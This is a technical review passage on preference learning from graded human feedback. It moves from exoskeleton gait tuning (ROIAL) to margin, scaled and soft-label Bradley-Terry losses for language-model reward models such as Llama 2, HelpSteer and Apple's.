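Li and colleagues tested ROIAL with three non-disabled people in Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that the company Wandercraft designed for people with paraplegia. The gaits differed in step length, step duration, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. Li and colleagues chose the first three because users in an earlier experiment had often suggested changing them, and added pitch to study its relationship with roll.

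Each person tried 40 gaits and labelled all of them, for a total of 120 labels. After every gait except the first, they could also state a preference between it and the previous one. The four labels had practical definitions:

- Very bad: the user feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never want to repeat the gait.
- Bad: the user dislikes the gait but does not feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
- Neutral: the user neither likes nor dislikes the gait and would try it again.
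- Good: the user likes the gait and would walk with it for a long time.

Li and colleagues used only four levels because they expected more levels to make the labels less reliable. A preference carries at most one bit of information, and a label with four levels carries at most two. The actual amount is smaller if the user is inconsistent or if some labels are much more likely than others.

ROIAL chose each of the first 30 gaits to be as informative as possible, favouring gaits for which the model's prediction was uncertain but the user would probably be sure of the answer. The last ten gaits tested its predictions, and the users did not know that the test had begun. Most of the predicted labels were within one level of the user's label, but with only four levels this is weak evidence of accuracy. Random guesses would be within one level 67 per cent of the time if predictions were spread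 evenly over the upper three levels and users' labels evenly over all four.

The estimated utilities also differed between people in ways that a search for the best gait would probably have missed. All three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch, but they disagreed about step length and duration. These patterns are tentative and worth following up, because they come from only three people with 30 training gaits each.

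The experiment did not include a version without labels, so the evidence for what labels add comes from simulations. Tucker and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each combination of feedback types, and results improved with every type they added. When the goal was to find the best action, they measured how far the chosen action fell short of the best one, which is a fair test of labels. When the goal was to learn the whole utility function, they measured errors in predicting labels. This measure favours models trained on labels, because preferences alone cannot place utilities relative to the thresholds. The simulated users also had fixed thresholds and followed the same noise formulas as the model, which may not be true of real users.

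### Avoiding the worst gaits

Li and colleagues call the "very bad" gaits the region of avoidance and all the others the region of interest. ROIAL estimates the boundary as it learns, and considers trying a gait only if

m + λs > t(1),

where m is the gait's estimated utility, s is the standard deviation of that estimate and t(1) is the threshold between "very bad" and "bad". A positive λ gives uncertain gaits the benefit of the doubt, and a negative λ excludes them.

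Suppose t(1) is −1 and a gait has an estimated utility of −1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. With λ = 0.45, the left side is −0.84, so ROIAL may try the gait. If feedback on similar gaits then reduces the standard deviation to 0.3 without changing the estimate, the left side falls to −1.07 and ROIAL excludes the gait. With λ = −0.45, ROIAL would have excluded it from the start.

Because the model treats the uncertainty in each utility as Gaussian, λ corresponds to a probability. Setting it to 0.45 allows any gait with more than an estimated 33 per cent chance of being outside the region of avoidance. ROIAL could therefore try a gait with an estimated 67 per cent chance of being one the user would never want to repeat. Li and colleagues report using 0.45 with people, although several of their simulations used −0.45, which requires at least a 67 per cent chance that the gait is acceptable.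 In simulation, the stricter setting led to fewer bad gaits without making predictions worse in the region of interest, so it seems the better choice for people too.

Either way, the rule limits discomfort but does not guarantee safety. Li and colleagues note that safe exploration methods treat unsafe actions as catastrophic, while an exoskeleton user can tolerate an occasional bad gait. They had already generated the gaits with a method designed to keep the exoskeleton stable, so preventing falls did not depend on the labels. They also left gaits predicted to be "very bad" out of the final test, which spared the users but meant that nobody checked whether those gaits were as bad as predicted.

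### Later exoskeleton studies

Some later researchers have used only comparisons, without labels. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) learns from choices between consecutive pairs of settings. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 rounds and report 90.7 per cent accuracy in a validation of the preferred settings. Comparisons can evidently be enough when the goal is to find a good setting and no setting is very unpleasant.

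In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) collected both preferences and ordered labels from nine healthy adults, using an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds and an elbow exoskeleton under five combinations of load and prior exercise. Participants labelled each setting unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable, which produced about 2,600 labels. The model converts these labels into extra comparisons instead of using thresholds, so that an acceptable setting beats an ambiguous one tried under the same conditions. A direct preference has a weight of 1, while the comparisons derived from one label split a total weight of 0.5 equally, so ten comparisons would each have a weight of 0.05.

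This avoids guessing the thresholds, but it discards the information the labels added in the example of the two bad gaits. Two unacceptable settings produce no comparison because their labels are equal. If a user found every setting unacceptable, the model could still rank them from the direct preferences and recommend the best, with no indication that the user would reject it. Baek and colleagues mainly studied how to share feedback between similar conditions, for which relative utilities are enough. A method that must avoid unpleasant settings would need to keep the thresholds.

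### If the user's standards drift

ROIAL fixes its thresholds before the session. This does little harm if a user is consistently strict, because adding the same amount to all the utilities and thresholds leaves both formulas unchanged. The model estimates lower utilities for that person. Fixed thresholds are more of a problem if the user becomes stricter or more lenient during the session.

With the same thresholds and noise as before, a user initially labels a gait with a utility of 0.3 "neutral" or better with a probability of 0.68. If the user's thresholds all rise by 0.6, this probability falls to 0.32, although the user likes the gait as much as ever. The model will then underestimate the utility of this gait and others like it. Preferences between consecutive gaits do not depend on the thresholds, so they remain correct. However, they do little to reduce this error when the fifth and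 thirty-fifth gaits are linked only by 30 noisy comparisons.

ROIAL may even cause such drift, because the user's recent experience improves as the algorithm learns to avoid the worst gaits. A gait that seemed neutral after several terrible ones may seem bad after several pleasant ones. Joachims and colleagues found that people clicked on less relevant links when the search results were worse overall, which suggests that their standards depended on the alternatives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the gaits may bias the labels.

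If the user becomes less tolerant over time, ROIAL will try some gaits that are now "very bad", but the new labels will help correct the model. If the user gets used to the exoskeleton and becomes more tolerant, old "very bad" labels will keep excluding gaits that are now acceptable. ROIAL does not retry excluded gaits, so only feedback on similar gaits can correct the mistake.

Utilities can drift too. Baek and colleagues suggest that strong assistance at the wrong moment in the step may have put participants off strong assistance in general. Such a change would show up in preferences, and the researchers propose giving less weight to older answers. This would also reduce the harm from drifting thresholds, but it would discard useful feedback from users whose standards had not changed.

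The procedure may have hidden some drift in participants' standards. When a participant preferred the setting with the lower label, the experimenters asked again for both the current label and the preference until the two agreed, and the model used only the final answers. A participant whose standards had just risen could produce this contradiction. The number of contradictions before correction would be useful evidence about noise and drift.

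The elbow experiment also allows a more direct check, because each condition began and ended with the same setting. Six people each completed five conditions, giving 30 pairs of labels for identical assistance. If the second label were usually lower, either the participants' standards or their liking for the setting would have changed. Tired arms could explain some of the difference, so a better test would also repeat the setting after a rest.

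## Fixed margins and weights for preference strength (Llama 2, HelpSteer2)

ROIAL's users gave a label and a preference as separate answers. People who judge chatbot responses often give both in a single answer, by saying which of two responses is better and by how much. Two widely cited methods put this grade of preference strength into the Bradley-Terry loss. Meta's, from 2023, subtracts a margin from the difference in reward, and NVIDIA's, from 2024, multiplies the loss by a weight. Meta dropped the margin in 2024. NVIDIA still used the weight in 2025, but it has also begun to train reward models that predict the grade directly.

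### How annotators grade a preference

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different variants of the chatbot and had to choose one. They then rated the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons in 14 batches.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale from -3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). It omits 0 so that annotators will look for small differences instead of declaring a tie. A separate option covers pairs in which both responses are too bad to compare. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" is for minor differences, and annotators who see no difference should choose the shorter response. "Better" applies when the worse response is still appropriate. "Much better" applies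 when one response is correct and the other is not, but also when they differ greatly in readability and formatting, so the same grade can describe very different faults.

Three to five people judged each pair, and their raw answers agreed only moderately. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.489. The researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and removed the 10 per cent of pairs where even these differed by more than two points. Kappa then rose to 0.843, but selecting the most similar answers raises agreement by construction. The final grade is the average of the three answers, rounded to a whole number, so the grades are treated as numbers before any loss is chosen. The researchers also excluded the 22 per cent of pairs with a final grade of 0, which can come from answers such as -1, -1 and 1. That left 7,118 pairs.

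### A margin inside the logarithm or a weight outside it

Let d be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one, and let m be the number assigned to the grade. The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d), and the two recipes change it to

margin loss = −log σ(d − m),

scaled loss = −m log σ(d).

The size of the gradient shows how strongly one comparison pushes the two rewards apart. It is σ(−d) for the plain loss, σ(m − d) for the margin loss and m σ(−d) for the scaled loss. The table gives these values for a "much better" pair with m = 3.

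| Reward difference d | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At d = 2, the model already ranks the pair correctly. The gradient of the plain loss is small by then, while that of the margin loss is six times as large. The gradient of the scaled loss is always exactly three times that of the plain loss, so scaling has most of its effect on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The margin loss has a larger gradient than the scaled loss once d exceeds about 0.85.

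Wang and colleagues object that the margin loss can be high for a correct prediction (2.13 when d = 1 and m = 3), and they suggest that this could lead the model away from correct predictions. This cannot happen for the pair itself, because the gradient always widens the gap in the correct direction. The margin could still do harm indirectly, by using a model's limited capacity on pairs already in the right order.

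None of the gradients ever reaches zero, so all three losses keep falling as d grows. For a "slightly better" pair with m = 1, the margin loss is 0.69 at d = 1, 0.13 at d = 3 and 0.0001 at d = 10, even though a gap of 10 is far larger than the margin for "much better". Neither recipe therefore ties a grade to a specific difference in reward, because the grade changes only the size of the gradient and the binary preference determines its direction.

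A comparison with the ordered logit explains why. In that model, the probability that a score s exceeds a threshold t is σ(s − t). With d as the score and m as the threshold, the margin loss is the negative log probability that the grade is at least as high as the one the annotator gave. The loss includes the grade's lower boundary but not its upper one, so nothing stops the gap for a slight preference from growing.

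Because the boundary is missing, developers also have to set the margins and weights by hand instead of learning them in training. Lowering the margin m always lowers the margin loss, and lowering the weight always lowers the scaled loss, so unconstrained training would push the margins down without limit and shrink the weights to zero.

### Conflicting verdicts

The grade cannot change which response a single comparison favours, but it can change which response gets the higher reward when annotators disagree. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, 70 per cent of verdicts are that A is slightly better and 30 per cent are that B is much better. The plain loss is lowest when A's reward is 0.85 higher than B's. With weights of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", the scaled loss gives verdicts for A a total weight of 0.7 and verdicts for B a total of 0.9, so it is lowest when B's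 reward is 0.25 higher. With margins of 1 and 3, the margin loss is lowest when A's reward is 1.31 higher.

The two recipes thus turn the same verdicts into opposite rankings. Under the margin loss, the gradient from one verdict with respect to the reward difference never exceeds 1, so a strongly convinced minority has little extra influence. Under the scaled loss, each of the minority's verdicts counts three times. A developer would probably want the scaled loss's ranking if B's supporters chose "much better" because A contains a factual error that the others missed, but the majority's ranking seems better if they only have strong tastes in formatting. NVIDIA's filtering removes many conflicts within a single pair, but not conflicts between similar pairs.

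### What the margin did for Llama 2

Meta tested two sets of margins on its reward model for helpfulness. For each grade, the table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons in which the model ranked the preferred response higher. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Margins, from strongest to weakest grade | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
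|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The margins raised accuracy most, by up to 1.6 points, on pairs whose responses differed most. Tripling the margins added only 0.3 points on these pairs and lost 0.7 points on nearly equal ones. *Llama 2* treats accuracy on clearly different responses as most important for improving the chatbot, which favours the larger margins, but the whole effect is small. Even a test set of 14,000 comparisons would give each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, although comparing models on the same pairs makes the differences somewhat more reliable.

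The model trained without margins never received the grades, yet its accuracy was 25 points higher on pairs with the strongest grade than on pairs with the weakest. Annotators agree more often about large differences than about small ones, so plain comparisons already carry some information about preference strength.

Meta also found that the margins made the scores more extreme and split them into two groups, and that larger margins did this more strongly. Disagreement among annotators may explain part of this. If annotators split 70 to 30 over similar pairs but always choose "significantly better", the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.85. A margin of 3 moves the lowest point to 3.29, so the gap becomes larger than the margin itself even though the annotators disagree. The scaled loss would leave the gap at 0.85 because the weights on the two sides cancel.

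Accuracy does not reveal this side effect because it depends only on the sign of d. But an agent trains on the scores themselves, so it would gain a lot of reward by moving a response from the low group to the high one and little by improving it within a group. Meta's researchers warned that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the scores and recommended more work on calibrating rewards.

A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had removed the margin because its benefit diminished as the data grew. This fits the argument that extra structure helps most when data are scarce, since a model with enough plain comparisons can learn preference strength from how consistently people agree. The margin's benefit may also have shrunk because, as Llama 2 improved from batch to batch, more pairs were graded "negligibly better", where the margin is 0.

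### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

HelpSteer2 made it possible to compare graded preferences with ordinary ratings. Its annotators first rated each response separately on five-level scales, including one for helpfulness, and then graded their preference between the two. The difference in helpfulness correlated strongly with the preference (0.90), partly because the same people gave the ratings and the preference, one after the other. But in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one response. Evidently, comparisons can capture differences that are too small to show on a five-level scale.

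Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They trained one to predict the helpfulness ratings with squared error, and others on the comparisons with the plain, margin or scaled loss. They also trained comparison models starting from the finished ratings model. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response.

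| Training signal | Starting from Llama 3.1 | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Ratings and scaled comparisons did about equally well, and the researchers concluded that the format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the annotations. Training with squared error on the level numbers worked at least as well as training with any comparison loss alone.

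Combining the two kinds of feedback, ratings first and then comparisons, gave the best result, 93.7. This rose to 94.1 when the researchers moved the model's parameters further in the direction they had shifted from the ratings model. A control experiment suggests that the comparisons contributed new information. When the researchers derived the comparisons from the ratings instead of collecting them separately, the second stage reached only 92.9, slightly below the ratings model alone. Training on comparisons first and then ratings gave 92.2. White and colleagues also suggested starting with ratings when training robots.

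The differences between losses should be interpreted with some caution because, for each entry in the table, the researchers tried three learning rates and up to four saved versions of the model, then reported the version with the best RewardBench score. This selection inflates the scores, possibly by different amounts for different losses. Removing 42 prompts that resembled RewardBench prompts changed the best result from 93.7 to 93.3, so the 0.3-point gap between ratings and scaled comparisons is not meaningful. The scaled loss's 1.2-point lead over the plain loss is more substantial. The scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher on difficult chat questions and 2.7 points higher on safety, but 1.9 points lower on reasoning.

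Cleaning the data affected the score about as much as the choice of loss did. The score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the researchers kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, and to 92.3 when they also averaged all the annotations instead of the three most similar.

The ratings model's scores are easier to interpret, an advantage that accuracy does not measure. They mostly stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful), so a developer can discard every response below a chosen level. The best comparison model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench responses, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. As with the exoskeleton gaits, comparisons rank the options without showing whether any is good enough. Training on ratings after comparisons probably worked badly because the model began with scores far outside the range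 it had to predict.

The study provides little evidence on whether using the grades leads to a better chatbot. The researchers used the plain, margin and scaled losses in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user requests, the three chatbots scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of about 2.7 points either way. The researchers credit the scaled version's results to its use of preference strength, but the differences are too small to support that. A reinforcement learning run with their best reward model reached 85.0, but they did not repeat it with reward models trained on the other losses.

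### Graded preferences since 2025

Most developers appear to discard the grade. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), using preference strength has not become standard, and the most common practice is to record only which response was chosen and which was rejected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the margin as a common extension of the Bradley-Terry loss, but its formula uses the same m for every pair, so the margin contains no information about preference strength.

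In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA released another 40,476 comparisons graded on the same scale from -3 to 3. These cover general requests, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. They trained their conventional reward models with the scaled loss, citing the 2024 result. But they also wrote that RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models, because top scores exceeded 95 per cent and some of its tasks favoured models trained on GPT-4's judgements. Since the 2024 comparison of losses relied on RewardBench, the case for the scaled loss is weaker than its continued use suggests.

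The same researchers also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. The best of these scored 84.2 per cent on RM-Bench and 75.1 per cent on JudgeBench, two harder tests, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 per cent for the best conventional models. The generative models needed more than 100 times as much computation for each judgement, and the researchers considered them much less practical for reinforcement learning.

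NVIDIA soon used such models for reinforcement learning anyway. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model that compares two responses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and then grades the preference from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3 and other data, with a reward based on how its scores and grade compare with the correct ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of model to compare every pair of responses the chatbot generates for a prompt.

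In this design, the model has to predict the grade, whereas the margin and scaled losses use it to adjust how strongly training pushes the two rewards apart. Predicting "far superior" for a slight preference is therefore an error here, but the same exaggerated gap would lower the margin and scaled losses. The new scale from 1 to 6 also puts all neighbouring grades one point apart. On the old scale from -3 to 3, the two slight preferences are two points apart because there is no 0.

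### Do the numbers matter?

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins and weights are not based on a model of how people choose grades, and that developers must reset them whenever the number or meaning of the grades changes. They raise the same objections to treating grades as soft labels, and propose learning thresholds from the data instead.

The numbers in use look arbitrary. HelpSteer2 weights its three grades 1, 2 and 3. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes weights of 1, 3 and 10 from an earlier reward model, INF-ORM, for one of its comparisons. (It calls them margins, but its formula is the scaled loss.) The choice matters when verdicts conflict. "Much better" verdicts for B outweigh "slightly better" verdicts for A once they exceed 25 per cent of the total with a weight of 3, or about 9 per cent with a weight of 10.

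A grade may not mean the same thing throughout one data set. In HelpSteer3, annotators from the company Scale AI graded three of the four subsets and most often chose "better" for one side or the other. Annotators from another company, Translated, graded the multilingual subset, and their grades clustered around 0. The researchers suspect that the companies trained their annotators differently, although easier prompts could also explain the difference. If the annotators simply have different grading habits, the scaled loss gives more influence to those who tend to choose stronger grades, and no fixed set of weights can correct this for both groups.

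The reasons to use fixed margins or weights are mainly practical. Either method changes one line of code, adds no parameters to train and leaves the reward model's form unchanged. The exact values may also matter little for accuracy, since tripling Meta's margins changed no grade's accuracy by more than 0.7 points. That leaves limited room for a more principled loss to improve accuracy. Afsharrad and colleagues report an advantage for learned thresholds, but it is not uniform.

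But the plain loss is even simpler, and Meta's experience suggests that it does nearly as well with enough comparisons. Fixed weights make most sense for a data set of a few thousand carefully graded pairs, such as HelpSteer2. They are a poor choice at any scale if a developer needs the size of the reward gap to be meaningful, because neither loss sets an upper boundary on the gap and more data will not change that.

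## Graded preferences as fractional votes

If each grade stands for a share of people, it also implies a specific reward gap, which neither margins nor weights can provide. Suppose that "slightly better" means that 65 per cent of people would prefer response A to response B. Training on one such grade then has the same effect as training on 65 votes for A and 35 for B and averaging the losses. If d is A's reward minus B's and p is the share of people who prefer A, the loss is

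loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

The number p is a soft label, because it can lie anywhere between the hard labels 0 and 1. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, which gives

d = log(p / (1 − p)).

The best gap between the two rewards is 2.94 when p is 0.95, 0.62 when p is 0.65, and 0 for a tie (p = 0.5). If the model already has a gap of 4 on a pair with p = 0.65, the slope of the loss is 0.33, so training moves the two rewards closer together.

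The same loss also equals −log σ(d) + (1 − p) d. The first term is the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is a penalty proportional to the gap d. The penalty per unit of gap is 0.35 for p = 0.65 and 0.05 for p = 0.95. At p = 1 the penalty disappears, and the gap can again grow without limit.

### Apple's targets

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model trained with this loss and used in training the language models behind Apple's writing and summarising features. Annotators chose the better of two responses and graded the strength of their preference at one of four levels, each with its own target p. For each target, the table adds the implied reward gap and the chance, p² + (1 − p)², that two randomly chosen people would prefer the same response.

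| Grade | Target p | Reward gap | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.91 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The evenly spaced targets produce unevenly spaced reward gaps. Moving from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21 to the gap, two and a half times as much as moving from "negligibly better" to "slightly better". Apple describes the targets as a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose, and does not derive them from how often annotators agreed. It reports that the loss worked better than Llama 2's margin loss, but gives no figures.

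The implied gaps also hold only when each pair is considered separately. Suppose annotators compare a good, a middling and a bad response, and call the better one "significantly better" in all three pairs. The three gaps cannot all be 2.94, because the gap between the good and bad responses must equal the sum of the other two. The loss is lowest when the gaps are about 2.31, 2.31 and 4.62.

Apple's annotators also graded each response on its own. For truthfulness, harmlessness and following instructions, the levels were major issue, minor issue and no issue. For length, they were too short, just right and too verbose, which are ordered but have the best level in the middle. The reward model predicts all these levels through extra outputs trained with ordinary cross-entropy, so the loss treats them as unordered classes. The extra outputs share the network's main layers with the reward but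 are not used directly to compute it. Apple found that they improved the reward model's accuracy, but again published no figures.

### When the average grade is right

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, worked out a condition under which fractional votes lead to the right rewards. Each possible answer gets a number Z between 0 (B is better) and 1 (A is better). For every pair of responses, the expected answer must equal the share of the population that prefers A:

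E[Z] = P(A preferred to B).

When annotators can answer only 0 or 1, their average answer estimates the share of people who prefer A, provided they are a representative sample and report their own preferences. If 65 per cent of people prefer A, a randomly chosen annotator answers 1 with probability 0.65, so the expected average is 0.65. Graded answers need a stronger assumption, because an answer of 0.75 is treated as an estimate that 75 per cent of people prefer A, and these estimates must be right on average.

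Liu and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd. The name recalls Francis Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), which found that a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox were collectively very accurate. The combined judgment can be accurate even when individual annotators are wrong, as long as their errors cancel out. Errors that most annotators share, such as overestimating how many people like long answers, will not cancel out.

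The condition fixes the average answer but not how often each answer occurs, so Liu and colleagues also need a probability model. Interpolation is a simple way to build one that meets the condition. If the true share is 0.65 and the possible answers are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, annotators answer 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.75 with probability 0.6. The average is then 0.65, and annotators give only the two answers on either side of the true share.

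### Why finer grades contain less noise

Because the loss is linear in the label, its average over many annotators depends only on their average answer. Under the condition, two-level and five-level feedback therefore lead to the same rewards with unlimited data. Finer grades make each label less noisy, which helps only when data are scarce. The next table uses interpolation with evenly spaced levels and a true share of 0.65. Its last column gives the number of labels needed to estimate that share with a standard error of 0.05.

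| Feedback | Variance of one label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.2275 | 91 |
| Three levels | 0.0525 | 21 |
| Five levels | 0.0150 | 6 |
| Exact share | 0 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues prove a related result about Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models fits noise. To compute it, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each training example and finds the model whose losses match the signs best. Because the signs are random, a close match shows only that the family is flexible. When complexity is high, a model's performance on new data can differ more from its performance on the training data.

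According to the theorem, finer feedback lowers this complexity. For example, an annotator who thinks that 75 per cent of people would prefer A, but may answer only "A" or "B", might toss a weighted coin to decide. For any fixed model, the average loss over many tosses equals the loss for the label 0.75. But the model is trained on the results of the tosses, and a flexible model can fit the noise in them. An annotator who can answer 0.75 directly does not add that noise.

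The theorem assumes that the finer grades are right on average. If annotators share a bias and their five-level answers average 0.55 when the true share is 0.65, more data will not remove the error of 0.1. With interpolation, the mean of these biased answers has a lower expected squared error than the mean of unbiased two-level answers only when there are 21 or fewer labels. Fine grades with a shared bias therefore suit small data sets better than large ones.

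### An experiment without human grades

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on Llama and Gemma models using binary, three-level, five-level and exact feedback, with five training runs for each. Reward models trained on finer feedback performed better, both on data like the training set and on unfamiliar data.

The researchers used a larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, to estimate a preference probability for each pair, and sampled every grade from these probabilities instead of collecting grades from people. The average grade equalled the "population" share by construction. The experiment supports the claim that finer labels help when this equality holds, but it cannot show whether it holds for human grades.

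Exact feedback in this experiment closely resembles knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's probabilities instead of hard labels. Liu and colleagues note that their theory may be relevant to distillation. A student model trained on its teacher's exact probabilities should do better than one trained only on sampled verdicts.

The researchers also softened the teacher's probabilities by dividing every reward gap by a temperature of 20/3. A gap of 10 then gives a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.99995. The temperature affects how much finer grades can help, because if nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, even five-level feedback would consist almost entirely of the two extreme answers.

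### Ties as a middle level

A soft label of 0.5 lets developers train on ties, which a binary loss has to discard. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* points out in its lay summary that an annotator who sees a tie but has only two options adds noise with either answer. HelpSteer2's preference scale, which has no tie, reflects the opposite view. Whether a tie option is better depends on the pair of responses. If people are evenly split, a forced choice is random, but if 60 per cent would prefer A after a careful look, annotators who all answer "tie" hide a real difference.

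In a further test, Liu and colleagues found that including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward models. Adding more ties cannot always help, because a model trained only on ties could minimise its loss by giving every response the same reward. Ties are probably most useful for reducing differences in reward that are based on irrelevant features. For example, if two equally good answers differ only in length, training on the tie discourages the model from rewarding the extra length.

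Annotators use ties differently. In the aesthetic comparisons of *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent across annotators, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. Annotators who declare many ties may simply have missed a difference, in which case the label 0.5 would be wrong.

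### Size, confidence or agreement

"Slightly better" can mean that the difference in quality is small, that the annotator is unsure, or that only a modest majority would agree. The theory requires the last meaning, but all three often occur together. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that annotators agreed substantially more when the systems they compared were clearly different than when they were close in quality. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes this link, since a larger reward difference always means a larger majority.

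The strength of a preference is a poor guide to how many people share it when they all notice the same small flaw or have strong, opposing preferences. If two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, nearly everyone would prefer the correct one, but only negligibly, so Apple's target would be 0.65 although the true share might be 0.99. If one response refuses a borderline request and the other complies, half the annotators might call the refusal significantly better and half significantly worse.

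Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual judgements from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred preference strength from the difference between two helpfulness ratings. If "significantly better" meant that 95 per cent of people would agree, at least one annotator for each of these pairs was badly mistaken. The finding shows that a single strong grade is poor evidence of consensus, but it does not refute the condition on averages, because such mistakes could still cancel out.

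However, most of these disagreements do not look like mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75 per cent of them to influences such as the length or complexity of a response or an underspecified prompt. If annotators grade according to their own tastes, soft labels count disagreement twice. Suppose 75 per cent of people prefer A, everyone calls their own favourite "slightly better", and that grade is given a target of 0.75. The average label is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the reward gap is 0.51 instead of the correct 1.10. Hard labels would have averaged 0.75, which gives the correct gap.

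Liu and colleagues' solution is to define the grades for annotators as population shares, for example by asking whether 75 per cent of the population would prefer a response. This makes the question match the theory, but annotators must set aside their own tastes and predict other people's. It would also make the targets less arbitrary. At present, "slightly better" becomes 60 per cent in the lay summary's example, which implies a reward gap of 0.41, and 75 per cent in Apple's, which implies a gap of 1.10.

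*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a more direct test of whether strong grades predict agreement. The researchers withheld one annotator's judgement of a HelpSteer3 pair and checked whether that annotator was more likely to prefer the same response as the others when the others gave stronger grades. They conclude that the grades are relevant, but that the test does not show that the grades are equally spaced or correspond to particular probabilities. They had to withhold a judgement because reusing the annotations that had formed the overall grade gave 100 per cent agreement at every strength except a tie.

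Developers could use the same procedure to set the targets. If a withheld annotator agrees with a "significantly better" grade 70 per cent of the time, p should be 0.70 rather than 0.95, and the gap 0.85 rather than 2.94. Typical agreement rates suggest that high targets should be rare. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators matched the original chatbot preferences 59 per cent of the time, and the paper cites a rate of 63 per cent from earlier work. Two people agree at least half the time on any two-way choice, and 91 per cent of the time if annotators split 95 to 5. So if the overall rate is 59 to 63 per cent, at most about a quarter to a third of response pairs can have a majority that large. Apple's annotators may have agreed more often.

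Agreement between annotators can also replace the grade as the measure of preference strength. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks comparisons by strength and trains a reward model on the ranking. On MultiPref, using agreement raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.0 points over the plain Bradley-Terry loss and matched that loss's final result with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. Stated grades worked better than random strengths or response times, so they do contain information. But measuring agreement requires several judgements per pair, which may cost more than collecting additional pairs with one judgement each.

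Some soft labels express confidence rather than a share of votes. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompting a language model to choose the better of two responses and using its probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" as training targets. The model can give A a probability of 0.99 even when people are evenly divided, and the reward gap will then reflect the model's confidence.

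Training on real vote shares can make a reward model less decisive overall without helping it identify the pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every annotator's verdict separately, which in effect gives each pair a soft label equal to its vote share. For MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed, these models gave their favoured response an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for models trained on majority verdicts. For pairs that annotators agreed were ties, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.66. The models trained on separate verdicts still predicted similar gaps for pairs that divided annotators and pairs that did not.

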